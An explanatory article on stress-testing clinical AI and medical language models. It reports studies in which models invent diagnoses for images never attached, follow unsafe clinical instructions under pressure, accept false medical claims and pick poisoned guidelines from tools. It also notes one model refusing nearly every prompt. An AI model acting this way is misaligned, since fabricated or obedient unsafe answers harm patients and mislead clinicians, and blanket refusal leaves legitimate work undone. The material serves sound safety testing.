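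Time affected the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (0 or 1), more than the change of pipeline did. The score worsened from 0.163 to 0.186 with time and to 0.189 with the change of pipeline. Ötles and colleagues call the model's calibration fair, but a model that gave every patient the average risk of 0.7 per cent would have had a Brier score of about 0.007. With so few infections, the score mostly reflects how high the predictions are, so its rise suggests that predictions generally went up. This is consistent with the fall in the share of flagged patients who had the infection, from 3.6 to 2.6 per cent.

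Individual patients' scores could be affected much more than these averages suggest. The two pipelines' scores for the same stays had a correlation of 0.9, but in 46 stays they differed by more than half the scale. In 41 of the 46, the live pipeline had failed to run on many of the patient's days in hospital. The live pipeline produced no scores on 10 of the study's 356 days, after a fault in the feed that reports admissions and transfers.

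### Injecting a fault

A hospital can look for such problems before they occur by breaking a copy of its own pipeline on purpose. This is called fault injection, and takes six steps:

1. Copy the whole pipeline, including its code tables and default values, and disconnect the copy from the wards so that no test alert reaches a clinician.
2. Replay past patients with nothing changed, and check that the copy reproduces the scores from live use.
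3. Change one setting at the point where the real fault would occur. A wrong unit belongs in the laboratory's message, ahead of any checks, so that the checks get a chance to catch it.
4. Replay the same patients.
5. Compare the two outputs patient by patient, and note whether any check raised an alarm.
6. Restore the setting before changing the next one.

The replay in step 2 also measures how much the outputs vary without a version change, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Only changes beyond this variation count as effects of a new version.

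The replay needs the data as they stood when the model made its prediction. Hospital databases often overwrite old values, and in Michigan the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result. A tester who replays the finished record therefore gives the model information it would not have had. Ötles and colleagues want hospitals to keep track of the database's state at every moment.

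Using live data from about the first half of the study, the researchers also replaced one group of variables at a time with the research database's values. This is similar to fault injection, except that it repairs the data instead of damaging them. Replacing the patients' earlier medications raised ROC-AUC from 0.769 to 0.787, the largest increase from any group. Replacing vital signs lowered it to 0.766, so the research database was not always the better source.

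A software fault made the two pipelines process the same information about patients' locations in the hospital differently. The remedy is to use the same code in both. Data on current medications were harder to fix because doctors often cancel or change orders. The team switched to records of the drugs nurses had given, which are available later but are more reliable.

### Loud and silent faults

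Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. American laboratories usually report it in milligrams per decilitre and most others in micromoles per litre, and 1 mg/dL equals 88.4 µmol/L. Suppose new laboratory software sends results in µmol/L to a model built for mg/dL. A healthy result of 1.0 mg/dL then arrives as 88.4. Even patients with failing kidneys rarely exceed 30 mg/dL, so a range check that rejects anything above 30 will catch almost every result within minutes.

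If the software deletes impossible kidney test results and replaces them with normal ones, the model will treat every patient as having healthy kidneys, and staff may not notice the error. The check that rejects these results also has to alert a person.

Some unit errors pass a range check. American laboratories report the nitrogen in urea, another waste product, in mg/dL, while many others report urea itself in mmol/L, which gives a number about 0.36 times as large. If software reads the mmol/L number as mg/dL, a patient with a dangerous 56 mg/dL appears to have 20, at the upper end of normal. A check on the average of all results would show a drop of almost two-thirds.

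Results that arrive six hours late would pass both checks, because every value was correct when the laboratory measured it. The delay can be detected only by comparing the time of measurement with the time of arrival, and the software may not record both. In a hypothetical replay of 1,000 past admissions, 50 of which ended in sudden deterioration, the delay changes the alerts as follows.

| | Alert with late results | No alert with late results |
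|---|---|---|
| Alert with prompt results | 80 | 20 |
| No alert with prompt results | 18 | 882 |

The total barely changes, from 100 alerts to 98, so a hospital that monitors only the number of alerts will see nothing wrong. But suppose 10 of the 20 lost alerts and 2 of the 18 new ones were for patients who deteriorated. If the model originally flagged 35 of the 50 such patients, it now flags 27, and sensitivity falls from 70 to 54 per cent.

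Comparing the same patients with and without the delay also makes the evidence stronger. The comparison depends only on the 12 deteriorating patients whose alerts changed. If the delay made no difference overall, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4 per cent of the time. With two separate groups of 50 patients, a difference in sensitivity this large would occur by chance about 10 per cent of the time.

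Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston has had faults of both kinds. Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems* describes a software upgrade that set off numerous spurious alerts, which staff were unlikely to miss. It also describes an alert about thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The alert stopped working when another system changed the drug's internal identifier. ThinkReliability, a consultancy, dates this failure from 2009 to February 2013. These alerts followed fixed rules, but a learned model that finds drugs by the same identifier would also fail to recognize a drug after its identifier changed.

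### Testing settings together

Some faults appear only when two settings change together. Four settings with three values each give 3⁴ = 81 configurations. If one replay takes a night, testing them all takes nearly three months. Most testers would settle for pairwise testing, which requires only that every pair of values occur together in at least one run. For four settings with three values each, nine runs are enough:

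| Run | Delay of results | Missing value becomes | Number format | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | last result | 32-bit | 1 |
| 2 | none | normal value | 16-bit | 2 |
| 3 | none | blank | 8-bit | 3 |
| 4 | 2 hours | last result | 16-bit | 3 |
| 5 | 2 hours | normal value | 8-bit | 1 |
| 6 | 2 hours | blank | 32-bit | 2 |
| 7 | 6 hours | last result | 8-bit | 2 |
| 8 | 6 hours | normal value | 32-bit | 3 |
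| 9 | 6 hours | blank | 16-bit | 1 |

Four settings with three values each form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations, for a total of 54. Each run covers six of these combinations, so nine runs can cover all 54 exactly once. Compared with testing every configuration, this approach saves more runs as the number of settings grows. Ten settings with three values each have 59,049 configurations, but fewer than 20 runs can cover every combination for every pair.

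Suppose the model makes its first prediction four hours after admission, using a blood test taken on arrival. With a six-hour delay, the result is still missing, and if the software fills in a normal value, a very sick patient looks healthy. The error requires both settings, because without a long delay there is no gap to fill, and if the software leaves the gap blank, the model can detect that the result is missing. The fault appears in run 8, but that run contains six pairs of settings, so the tester has to reset the settings one at a time to find the pair responsible.

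Pairwise testing can miss faults that occur only when three particular values are combined. The nine runs cover only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values. If version 2 of the model reads blanks as zeros, a zero will reach the first prediction only when version 2 is combined with a six-hour delay and blanks. No run combines these three values, so the tests would miss this fault. The method also covers only the values on the list, so it does not test a 12-hour delay. Some values may also be incompatible. If version 3 does not run with 8-bit numbers, for example, the tester has to drop run 3 and cover its other pairs in other runs.

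### A diagnosis without an image

If software loses an X-ray before it reaches an ordinary image classifier, the classifier stops because it has no input. A vision-language model, which accepts text and images together, can still answer from the text. *Absent-Byte Diagnoses*, a 2026 audit by Siddharth Vohra of Carnegie Mellon University, tested for this fault, according to Distractify's press article *Siddharth Vohra*. Five hosted models were told that an image was attached when none was, and had to reply in a fixed format with a field for the diagnosis. They filled in that field in 617 of 3,000 calls (20.6 per cent). When told that no image was attached, they never filled it in across 19,350 calls. If the calls were independent, a true rate of such diagnoses above about 1 in 6,500 would be unlikely.

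According to the article, this suggests that the problem is the mismatch between prompt and attachment rather than the models. Both the false statement and the choice of model seem to matter a great deal. In *Hearsay*, the study that the audit expanded, Vohra (2026) made 11,700 calls to three models with prompts that falsely announced one attachment. Most of the prompts also gave the patient's age, sex and race. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 named a disease at least once in all 36 combinations of patient and image type, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never named one.

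The invented diagnoses were often plausible, so a clinician who saw only the answer would have little reason to doubt it. For a 65-year-old white man asking about a skin mole, Claude answered melanoma in 94 of 100 calls. Vohra points out that melanoma is more common in older white men, so the experiment does not show whether the model had learned a bias or a correct prevalence. A tester could also miss the fault by writing "lesion" instead of "mole", because Claude declined every time with that wording.

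Whether anyone notices the missing image depends on which part of the reply the next program reads. In 62 of its 94 melanoma replies, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that the image was missing but still named melanoma in the diagnosis field. Software that stores only the diagnosis field would lose this warning, and an auditor who read only the reasoning would count these replies as refusals. Asking the model whether it had received an image did not help, because it answered yes in that field in all 100 replies. In the later audit, 114 of the 617 diagnoses came with another field marking diagnosis as impossible. Rejecting these contradictory replies would still let 503 diagnoses through.

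The audit's figures come from an article that quotes only Vohra, although some of its results for GPT-5.4 match those in *Hearsay*. A separate preprint by Mohammad Asadi of Stanford University and others, described in Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, supports the general finding. The researchers tested 12 models with and without images. Without an image, the models usually described one anyway, and their medical answers leaned towards conditions that need immediate follow-up.

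Vohra's proposed safeguard runs in the calling software and does not rely on the model. The software keeps its own record of the task and its images, compares the finished request with this record before sending it, and checks again before releasing the diagnosis. Distractify reports that three versions of the safeguard accepted all 1,118 valid test cases and blocked all 5,047 faulty ones. This shows that programmers can implement the rule correctly, but the researchers specified the faulty cases, so the result is little evidence of how the safeguard would handle faults they had not thought of.

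### Exact copies of faults with unknown frequencies

If the change log shows that a code table will change next month, the tester can load the new table into the copied pipeline. The replay should then closely predict how scores will change, as long as next month's patients resemble those in the replay. It will not predict how staff respond. For example, new screens may change what nurses record and when.

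The frequency of configuration faults is much harder to find out. AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, a US government summary of the study that described the Boston alerts, reports that most health systems surveyed had at least one malfunction in the previous 12 months. In that small survey, 27 of 29 chief medical information officers reported malfunctions like those in Boston. David Bates, one of the researchers, told Health Data Management that the known cases were the "tip of the iceberg". They are also a biased sample, because people report only the faults they notice, and they notice those with obvious effects more easily. The 10 days lost in Michigan, about 3 per cent of the study, provide a rare published rate, but only for one model at one hospital. Vohra's audit cites public software updates that lost images or instructions, but does not estimate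 how often this happens in hospitals.

Change logs are incomplete too. At the Boston hospital, another system changed the identifier for amiodarone, and somebody accidentally edited the rule behind a lead-screening alert. A log of planned changes to the alerts would have shown neither change. Testers therefore need the logs of every system that feeds the model, and can also test for faults known from other hospitals. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) found in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* that similar faults recurred across organisations and record systems, including faults caused by updated codes, software upgrades and moves between computing environments.

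Rough guesses about how often faults occur can help a tester decide what to test first, because how long a fault goes unnoticed may matter more than its frequency. If a unit error occurs once a month and a range check exposes it within an hour, the model runs on wrong units for at most 12 hours a year. A lost drug code that occurs once in ten years but lasts for four, about as long as the amiodarone fault, affects the model for an average of about 3,500 hours a year. Even if the code were lost only once in a thousand years, it would account for more hours than the unit error.

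## Altered notes and prompts for language models

Hospitals increasingly use large language models to summarise notes and answer patients' questions. These models base their answers on all the text they receive, so a clinician's spelling, a patient's tone or a programmer's instructions can affect the result. Testers can alter any of this text, but the methods that limit changes to an image do not apply to text.

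### No pixel budget for words

A tester can limit how much each pixel in an image changes and expect the disease to stay visible if the limit is small enough. Text has no comparable measure. The closest is edit distance, the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another, but it does not reliably track changes in meaning. Deleting "no" and a space turns "no chest pain" into "chest pain". Adding one letter turns 5 mg into 5 mcg, a thousandth of the dose. Replacing three letters turns hydroxyzine, which relieves itching, into hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. Yet "The patient denies chest pain" and "She says her chest doesn't hurt" mean the same thing, though most of their characters differ.

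The size of a change therefore does not show whether it preserves the label. Somebody who understands the note has to decide whether the model should give the same answer for the altered version, give a different one, or query the text.

| Change | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and formatting | "chset pain", lost line breaks | Same answer |
| Paraphrase and tone | "My chest is really killing me" for "I have severe chest pain" | Same answer |
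| Irrelevant detail | The patient's daughter has moved house | Same answer |
| Swapped drug name, same drug | A brand name replaces the generic name | Same answer |
| Swapped drug name, plausible drug | Apixaban replaces warfarin in a question about routine clotting tests | Different answer |
| Swapped drug name, implausible drug | Hydralazine replaces hydroxyzine for an itchy rash | Query |
| Missing context | A question about a dose omits the patient's kidney function | Query |
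| False statement | The note advises a harmful or useless treatment | Query or correction |

The classes have exceptions. A typing error in a dose is a false statement. In a psychiatric note, agitated wording may be a symptom, and adding "maybe" to a report of weakness in one arm makes the symptom less certain. There is no need to ask about a missing fact if the answer doesn't depend on it. A written task specification of the kind Xian and colleagues propose can settle such cases before testing.

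Testers also have to include unaltered notes, because a model that queries every note passes every test for missing context and false statements. Such a model is as useless as a risk model that gives every patient the same score, since it doesn't distinguish altered notes from unaltered ones.

### A false recommendation in a discharge summary

Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested language models with false statements in *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that they gave more than 3.4 million prompts to 20 models, including GPT-4o, Llama-3, Gemma and some models trained specifically for medicine.

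According to HealthManagement's summary, *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*, two physicians inserted one invented recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes. One was that a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk. The researchers also used 140 health myths from public forums and a set of simulated cases. In the basic prompt, they asked the model to identify anything medically incorrect or fabricated. In other versions, they presented the same content with one of ten kinds of faulty argument, such as an appeal to a senior doctor's authority.

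With the basic prompt, the models accepted the false claim in about 32 per cent of cases overall, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Dennstädt gives rates of 46.1 per cent for the discharge notes and 8.9 per cent for the forum posts. The rate was also low for the simulated cases.

Most of the faulty arguments made the models less likely to accept the claim or had little effect. Saying that many people supported the claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points, to roughly one in eight. Saying that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed the claim raised acceptance overall, as did saying that ignoring it could have serious consequences. Neither of these two arguments changed acceptance much for the forum posts.

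Acceptance rates also varied greatly between models. GPT-4o accepted 10.6 per cent of the false claims, while Gemma-3-4b-it accepted more than 60 per cent. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training) accepted more than 45 per cent on average, and those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25 per cent.

Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, said in a statement quoted by Reuters that for these models the way a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct. The comparison of arguments partly supports him, because the claim stayed the same while the wording around it changed. The comparison of sources is weaker evidence, because the discharge notes and forum posts contained different claims. A recommendation to avoid citrus fruit before a blood test is harder to recognise as false than one to put garlic in the rectum. A cleaner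 test would put the same claim in both a discharge note and a forum post.

A low rate of accepting false claims can also be misleading. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none because it refused to answer almost every prompt. The models named here date from 2024 and 2025, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

### Unsafe instructions and a brief reminder

A false statement can also take the form of an instruction. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) tested how 20 models responded to requests that conflicted with patient safety. In one case, the chart recommends repeat blood tests and a visit within a week, but the instruction for that day is to arrange neither, to reduce workload. The model chooses one of four actions, two of which are potentially harmful. The study appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and in *Communications Medicine* that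 September.

The researchers used 501 variants of 50 invented cases and 100 cases based on recommendations in real discharge records. Each appeared in a neutral framing and under six kinds of pressure, such as urgency, an order from a superior or an assurance that somebody else would take responsibility. Each framing had three phrasings. The prompt contained either no reminder or one of three brief ones, which told the model to verify or escalate if a choice conflicted with safety. Every combination ran ten times, which accounts for the total:

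601 cases × 20 models × 7 framings × 3 phrasings × 4 reminder settings × 10 runs = 10,096,800 outputs

| Potentially harmful choices (%) | No reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | 10.6 | 7.2 |
| Cases from real discharge records | 46.6 | 24.5 |
| All cases | 16.6 | 10.1 |

Market Business News reports that 19 of the 20 models improved. The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of cases, five-sixths of which were invented. With equal numbers of invented and other cases, the rates would have been 28.6 and 15.9 per cent.

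Social pressure affected the models' choices much less than the reminder did. Without a reminder, models chose a harmful action in 44.4 per cent of the discharge cases when the unsafe instruction was framed neutrally, and in 48.6 per cent when it came with the most effective pressure.

Omar and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 6.4 to 6.5 points for the overall reduction. The interval is this narrow because they treat millions of outputs as separate observations, although the outputs come from only 150 clinical situations. If the discharge cases are a random sample of such cases, the rate of 46.6 per cent could be up to about 10 points too high or too low. Market Business News notes that the published paper does not claim to estimate the risk from systems in use.

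Accounts also differ on which models were tested. Market Business News calls them open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. The preprint describes a mix of proprietary, open-source and medically trained models, and names them only in its supplement. The preprint already contained the same overall rates, so the results cannot cover models released after March 2026.

### Why each version needs several runs

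Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In the safety-reminder study, 80.4 per cent of the groups of ten identical runs gave the same category of response every time. In the other groups the category varied, and some included both safe and harmful choices.

A tester who runs the original and altered notes once each can easily mistake random variation between runs for an effect of the alteration. If a model gives a harmful answer to the original note with probability p, two runs of that note disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). When p is 0.3, an alteration with no effect would therefore seem to change the answer in 42 per cent of such comparisons.

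Now suppose the alteration really does raise the probability to p′ = 0.5. One run of each version will disagree with probability

p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p) = 0.50

The rate of harmful answers is 30 per cent for the original note and 50 per cent for the altered one. Two runs of the original disagree 42 per cent of the time and two runs of the altered note 50 per cent, an average of 46 per cent. A run of the original and a run of the altered note disagree 50 per cent of the time, only 4 points above that average. In general, the difference is (p′ − p)², where p and p′ are the rates of harmful answers for the original and altered notes, so even a serious rise in harmful answers has little effect on the number of changed answers. Comparing the two rates shows the rise directly.

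Ten runs still give only a rough estimate for a single note. In this example, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 21 points, as large as the effect. Averaged over 100 such notes, it falls to about 2 points. Ten safe answers in a row do not show that a note is safe, because a model with a 25 per cent chance of a harmful answer would produce them in about one of every 18 sets of ten runs.

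### Tone and gender

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences in how patients describe the same illness affect a model's advice more than a doctor's. They took 1,954 cases from four collections, including patients' posts on Reddit, summaries about people with cancer, and examination questions. They removed cases in which gender was medically relevant, then had GPT-4o swap the patient's gender or remove all signs of it. GPT-4o also rewrote the Reddit and cancer cases in more expressive or more uncertain language.

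Five models answered three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see a clinician in person, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted. Ten physicians read a subset, and none saw two versions of the same case. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians on the original version.

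GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original cases (91.7 against 90.5 per cent), but its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the language became more expressive, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 15.9. DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more than 12 points under every kind of change, including the two that affected only gender. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the changes frequently made this worse.

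The rewriting may have changed the medical content as well as the tone. To check this, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the cases where most physicians gave the same answer to both versions. The table shows the average change in accuracy on these cases across the four kinds of alteration.

| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | In-person visit | Test, referral or other resource |
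|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −12.5 | −19.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −16.3 | −15.6 |

The physicians' stability here does not show that they are robust, because the researchers kept only the cases on which the physicians had been stable. The models' losses in accuracy are more informative, because the researchers did not select cases by the models' answers, and random variation should lower accuracy on the original and altered versions about equally. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that the check is still imperfect, since two versions can receive the same yes-or-no answer without being clinically equivalent.

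*The MedPerturb Dataset*, an earlier study by Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), shows how rewording a note can change its clinical content. Its prompt for uncertain language told a small model, Llama-3-8B, to add words such as "kind of", "possibly" and "maybe". "I possibly had chest pain" is weaker evidence of a heart attack than "I had chest pain", and a doctor might reasonably act on the difference. The study tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama-3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med, and compared them with 36 medical students, who agreed with one another only modestly.

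That study also turned written cases into simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, then summarised what the patient had said. The students recommended fewer tests and more care at home from these versions, while the models' recommendations barely changed. This does not necessarily make the models more robust, because the conversation may have left out a finding, and a changed answer could then be right. On the cases with altered gender and tone, the models recommended tests for nearly everyone and home care for almost no one. If they did so here too, their recommendations would have varied little however the text was changed.

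Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different social backgrounds for the patient. The models occasionally changed their recommendations about urgency, tests or treatment even though the clinical details stayed the same.

Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, tested somewhat newer models on 690 medical scenarios, many with altered wording, missing context or conflicting details. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 averaged 0.979 and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973, but Claude scored 0 on at least one scenario. GPT-5 did the initial grading, including of its own answers, and people checked about a tenth of the grades. The researchers all worked for John Snow Labs, a vendor. They did not report scores for the same scenarios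 without alterations, so the averages do not show how much the alterations lowered scores. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both date from 2025. Vohra's missing-image tests included models from 2026 but did not alter the wording of real notes.

### Settings that alter the answer to an unchanged note

Software wraps each note sent to a language model in a *prompt template*, the fixed instructions that tell the model its role, its task and the form of its answer. The safety reminder was a change to this template, and it halved the harmful choices on discharge cases with no change to the chart. In a 2025 study of invented medical terms, six models repeated or elaborated on false details in up to 83 per cent of simulated cases, according to Medical Economics (2025). A one-line caution similarly cut these errors nearly in half, according to The Independent's *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to repeating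 false medical information, experts warn*. A hospital that rewords its template should therefore rerun its tests, even if the change looks cosmetic.

Many systems also search a library of guidelines and add the relevant passages to the prompt, a step called retrieval. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the same models with and without retrieval. Retrieval lowered the share of answers with unsupported content from 42 to 4 per cent, as judged by an automated system. Accuracy improved mainly in the weaker models.

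The benefit of retrieved passages depends on their being correct. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, models had to choose between genuine and altered guidelines. When the alteration affected safety, such as a missing allergy warning or a changed dose, the models chose the harmful version in 2,984 of 5,332 trials (56 per cent), slightly worse than chance. GPT-4.1 recognised 98 per cent of outdated versions and 92.5 per cent of invented citations, but had no advantage when the medical content was wrong. DeepSeek Reasoner, the best model overall, was right less than half the time about missing warnings and wrong doses. Testers should therefore replace a retrieved passage with an outdated or faulty one while keeping the patient's note the same.

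*Sampling temperature* controls how much chance enters the choice of words. If a model's internal scores favour "yes" over "no" by d, and these are the only options, then at temperature T

P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose a model scores "yes" 0.1 higher than "no" for the original note, and 0.1 lower after a typing error. At a temperature of 0.7, which *The MedPerturb Dataset* used, the share of "yes" answers falls from about 54 to 46 per cent. At a temperature close to zero, it falls from 100 to 0 per cent. The typing error changes the scores by the same small amount in both cases. A low temperature makes repeated answers agree, which looks like stability, but it also means that a small change in nearly tied scores can reverse every answer. Testers should use the temperature of the live system, and a few extra runs at a higher one can show which answers were nearly tied.

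The model version can change any of these results. Guan and colleagues cite radiology questions on which GPT-4's results changed between versions. If a supplier replaces the model after the original notes are run but before the altered ones are, the tester cannot separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the altered notes. The tester should fix the version and run both sets of notes in mixed order. Omar and colleagues also recommend repeating safety tests after every model update, according to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*.

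### Invented errors and real ones

Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies published up to September 2025. They judged that 11 used scenarios that could plausibly arise in clinical work, 19 did not, and 3 were mixed. In 15 of the 19, the main problem was that the tests were meant to deceive the model, for example by hiding instructions in an image or asking it to justify an answer known to be wrong.

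Their criteria are useful for designing a test. A false statement is plausible if it could come from a patient's faulty memory, a mistake at handover or incomplete documentation. Missing information is plausible if the note says "not documented", but not if a tester replaces each key term with a mask symbol. They also count swapping a patient's gender as implausible, which seems too strict. The swap tests whether the model treats two patients who could both exist alike, so it need not represent an event in anyone's care.

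Even if the false recommendations in a test are plausible, how often they occur in real discharge notes is still unknown. A model that accepted 46.1 per cent of them would accept about two per 1,000 notes at a hospital where five in every 1,000 contained one, and about 23 at a hospital where 50 did.

Invented errors may also be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Researchers need a statement that is certainly false, so they tend to choose advice like the cold milk. A real note is more likely to list a drug the patient has stopped taking, or a dose that would be right for somebody else. Staff may then copy the mistake into later notes, so that several documents repeat it. When a test inserts an error into only one note, the others contradict it, and a model that receives them all is more likely to notice it.

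Hospitals can build a more realistic test from corrected notes. When a record system keeps both versions of a note, the original contains a real error and the correction shows what a clinician decided should have been there. Testers can run the model on both versions several times and check whether it flags the error or repeats it. Corrected notes will over-represent mistakes that are easy to spot, so clinicians should also review a random sample of uncorrected notes.

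## Testing a deployed model and reading the result

A hospital can use these methods to routinely check the models it already uses. It needs a copy of each model's software, archived records of past patients with confirmed diagnoses, and some advance notice of changes.

### A procedure for hospitals

1. List the changes expected over the next year. Maintenance schedules show when staff will replace or recalibrate scanners, software plans show updates to the record system and the model, and laboratories announce new tests and units.
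2. Choose a perturbation for each change. Set its severity from measurements where they exist, and add a weaker and a stronger level in case the measurements are wrong.
3. Write down the largest acceptable loss of performance, and check that the archive holds enough patients to measure it.
4. Run a copy of the model, cut off from patient care, on the same patients with and without the perturbation. The copy that staff use for fault injection will do.
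5. Report the results for each patient group as well as for all patients together.
6. Repeat the tests after every update to the model or the software around it. Once a planned change has happened, compare the real loss with the predicted one.

The limit has to be set before the results are known, because a tester who has seen a loss of 6 points can easily find reasons to accept it. The limit also needs a rule for uncertainty, since a test on too few patients may miss a real loss. If the hospital requires the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for the loss to lie below the limit, a test that is too small fails.

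### A planned scanner replacement

Suppose a hospital uses a model that flags pneumothorax on chest X-rays, and will replace its X-ray detectors in March. Its archive has 400 X-rays with a confirmed pneumothorax. The model flags 340 of them, a sensitivity of 85 per cent. The hospital will accept a loss of at most 5 points, both overall and for patients X-rayed standing up or lying down. (It would test X-rays without the disease in the same way, to count false alarms.)

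Another hospital already has the new detector and sends images of a phantom. These images have less noise, softer edges and a different tone curve than the old detector's images of the same phantom. The tester applies these differences to the archived X-rays and runs the copy on the altered X-rays.

| Patients with pneumothorax | Number | Flagged before | Alerts lost | Alerts gained | Loss of sensitivity in points (95% interval) |
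|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 320 | 282 | 5 | 5 | 0.0 (−1.9 to 1.9) |
| Lying down | 80 | 58 | 9 | 1 | 10.0 (2.6 to 17.4) |
| All | 400 | 340 | 14 | 6 | 2.0 (−0.2 to 4.2) |

If b of n patients lose their alert and c gain one, the loss is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The model passes overall because 4.2 is below 5, but it fails for patients lying down. This failure doesn't show in the overall figure because four-fifths of the patients were standing.

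The group of patients lying down was also too small for the test. Even if five patients had lost an alert and five had gained one, the interval would have run from about −8 to 8 points, and the group would still have failed. With the same share of changed results, the hospital would need about 190 patients lying down to lower the interval's upper end to 5 points. It could have calculated this number in step 3 by guessing how many results would change.

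Testing at other severities shows how much the result depends on the phantom measurement. Suppose the group has a net loss of 3 alerts at half the measured strength, 8 at the measured strength and 17 at one and a half times that strength. A modest error in the measurement would then change the result a lot. The hospital could ask the manufacturer for a sharper processing setting and test again. It could also lower the alert threshold for X-rays taken lying down, though this would cause more false alarms, or have a radiologist read those X-rays promptly whatever the model's output. When the detector arrives, staff can compare the model's scores on the first few hundred patients with the simulated scores without needing any diagnoses.

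### Equal accuracy and different behaviour

If the supplier offers a new version of the model before March, with the same ROC-AUC on ordinary test data, it may still react differently to the new detector than the old version did. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Something arbitrary, such as the random seed (the number that fixes the network's starting weights), determines which of these models the developer gets.

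They train the same model several times with different random seeds, then compare how much the copies differ on ordinary data and in a stress test. Fifty copies of a ResNet-50 classified an average of 75.9 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

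Ten copies of a diabetic retinopathy model differed more in ROC-AUC on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data than on 3,712 ordinary test images. The smaller sample is unlikely to explain this (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had similar calibration on all the familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

The evidence from ten copies of a model for skin conditions is weaker. The copies differed in accuracy on one skin type (798 images) by more than chance would usually produce (p = 0.03), but chance could explain the differences on the other three types tested. With four comparisons, at least one p value this low would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time.

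The most detailed medical experiment concerns a model that predicts acute kidney injury within 48 hours, trained on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose this injury from the level of creatinine in the blood. Hospital staff measure creatinine in most patients in the morning, as part of routine tests, and again later in the day mainly in patients they are worried about. The injury was about equally common at all hours, but was present at 6.2 per cent of the creatinine samples taken between midnight and 6 am, compared with 9.2 per cent of those taken after 6 pm. A model can therefore use the time of a blood test to help predict the injury, but this may not work at a hospital with a different routine.

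D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks, five seeds for each of three designs. They moved each patient's whole record to another time of day, and then also removed every blood test outside a basic panel of seven. The table shows results for midnight to 6 am, measured as the area under the precision-sensitivity curve, adjusted for prevalence and multiplied by 100.

| | Ordinary data | Times moved | Times moved and tests removed |
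|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, seed 1 | 35.43 | 35.03 | 34.25 |
| LSTM, seed 5 | 35.51 | 34.85 | 33.72 |
| Gap between best and worst of 15 | 1.21 | 1.64 | 1.96 |

The network with seed 5 was marginally better on ordinary data and worse in both stress tests. These gaps are small, but the networks' individual decisions differed more. The researchers compared two LSTMs that differed only in their seeds, using early-morning samples moved to the afternoon with the extra tests removed. Altering the samples this way eliminated 1,400 of one LSTM's warnings and added 394, and it eliminated 1,206 of the other's and added 764. Only 423 of the eliminated warnings and 103 of the added ones were common to both LSTMs. Each LSTM's decision changed on well under 1 per cent of the roughly 333,000 early-morning samples.

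The networks did not need to know the time of day to make accurate predictions. An LSTM trained without it scored 36.8 on ordinary data, compared with 34.6 to 36.6 for the others. However, a small added network could still predict the time of day from this LSTM's internal values with 85 per cent accuracy, so a model can still encode the information in a deleted field.

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies to one trained model, not to its design or training method. A hospital choosing between two versions should therefore test the exact files it would install, using data from the same patients. If both are equally accurate on ordinary data, the better choice is the one whose accuracy falls less under the changes the hospital expects. The hospital should run every test on its list, because performance on one of the researchers' stress tests usually predicted performance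 on another poorly. If a supplier trains many copies and picks the one with the best stress test results, part of that copy's lead is luck, and testing it on new patients will give a fairer estimate.

### When a pass or a failure misleads

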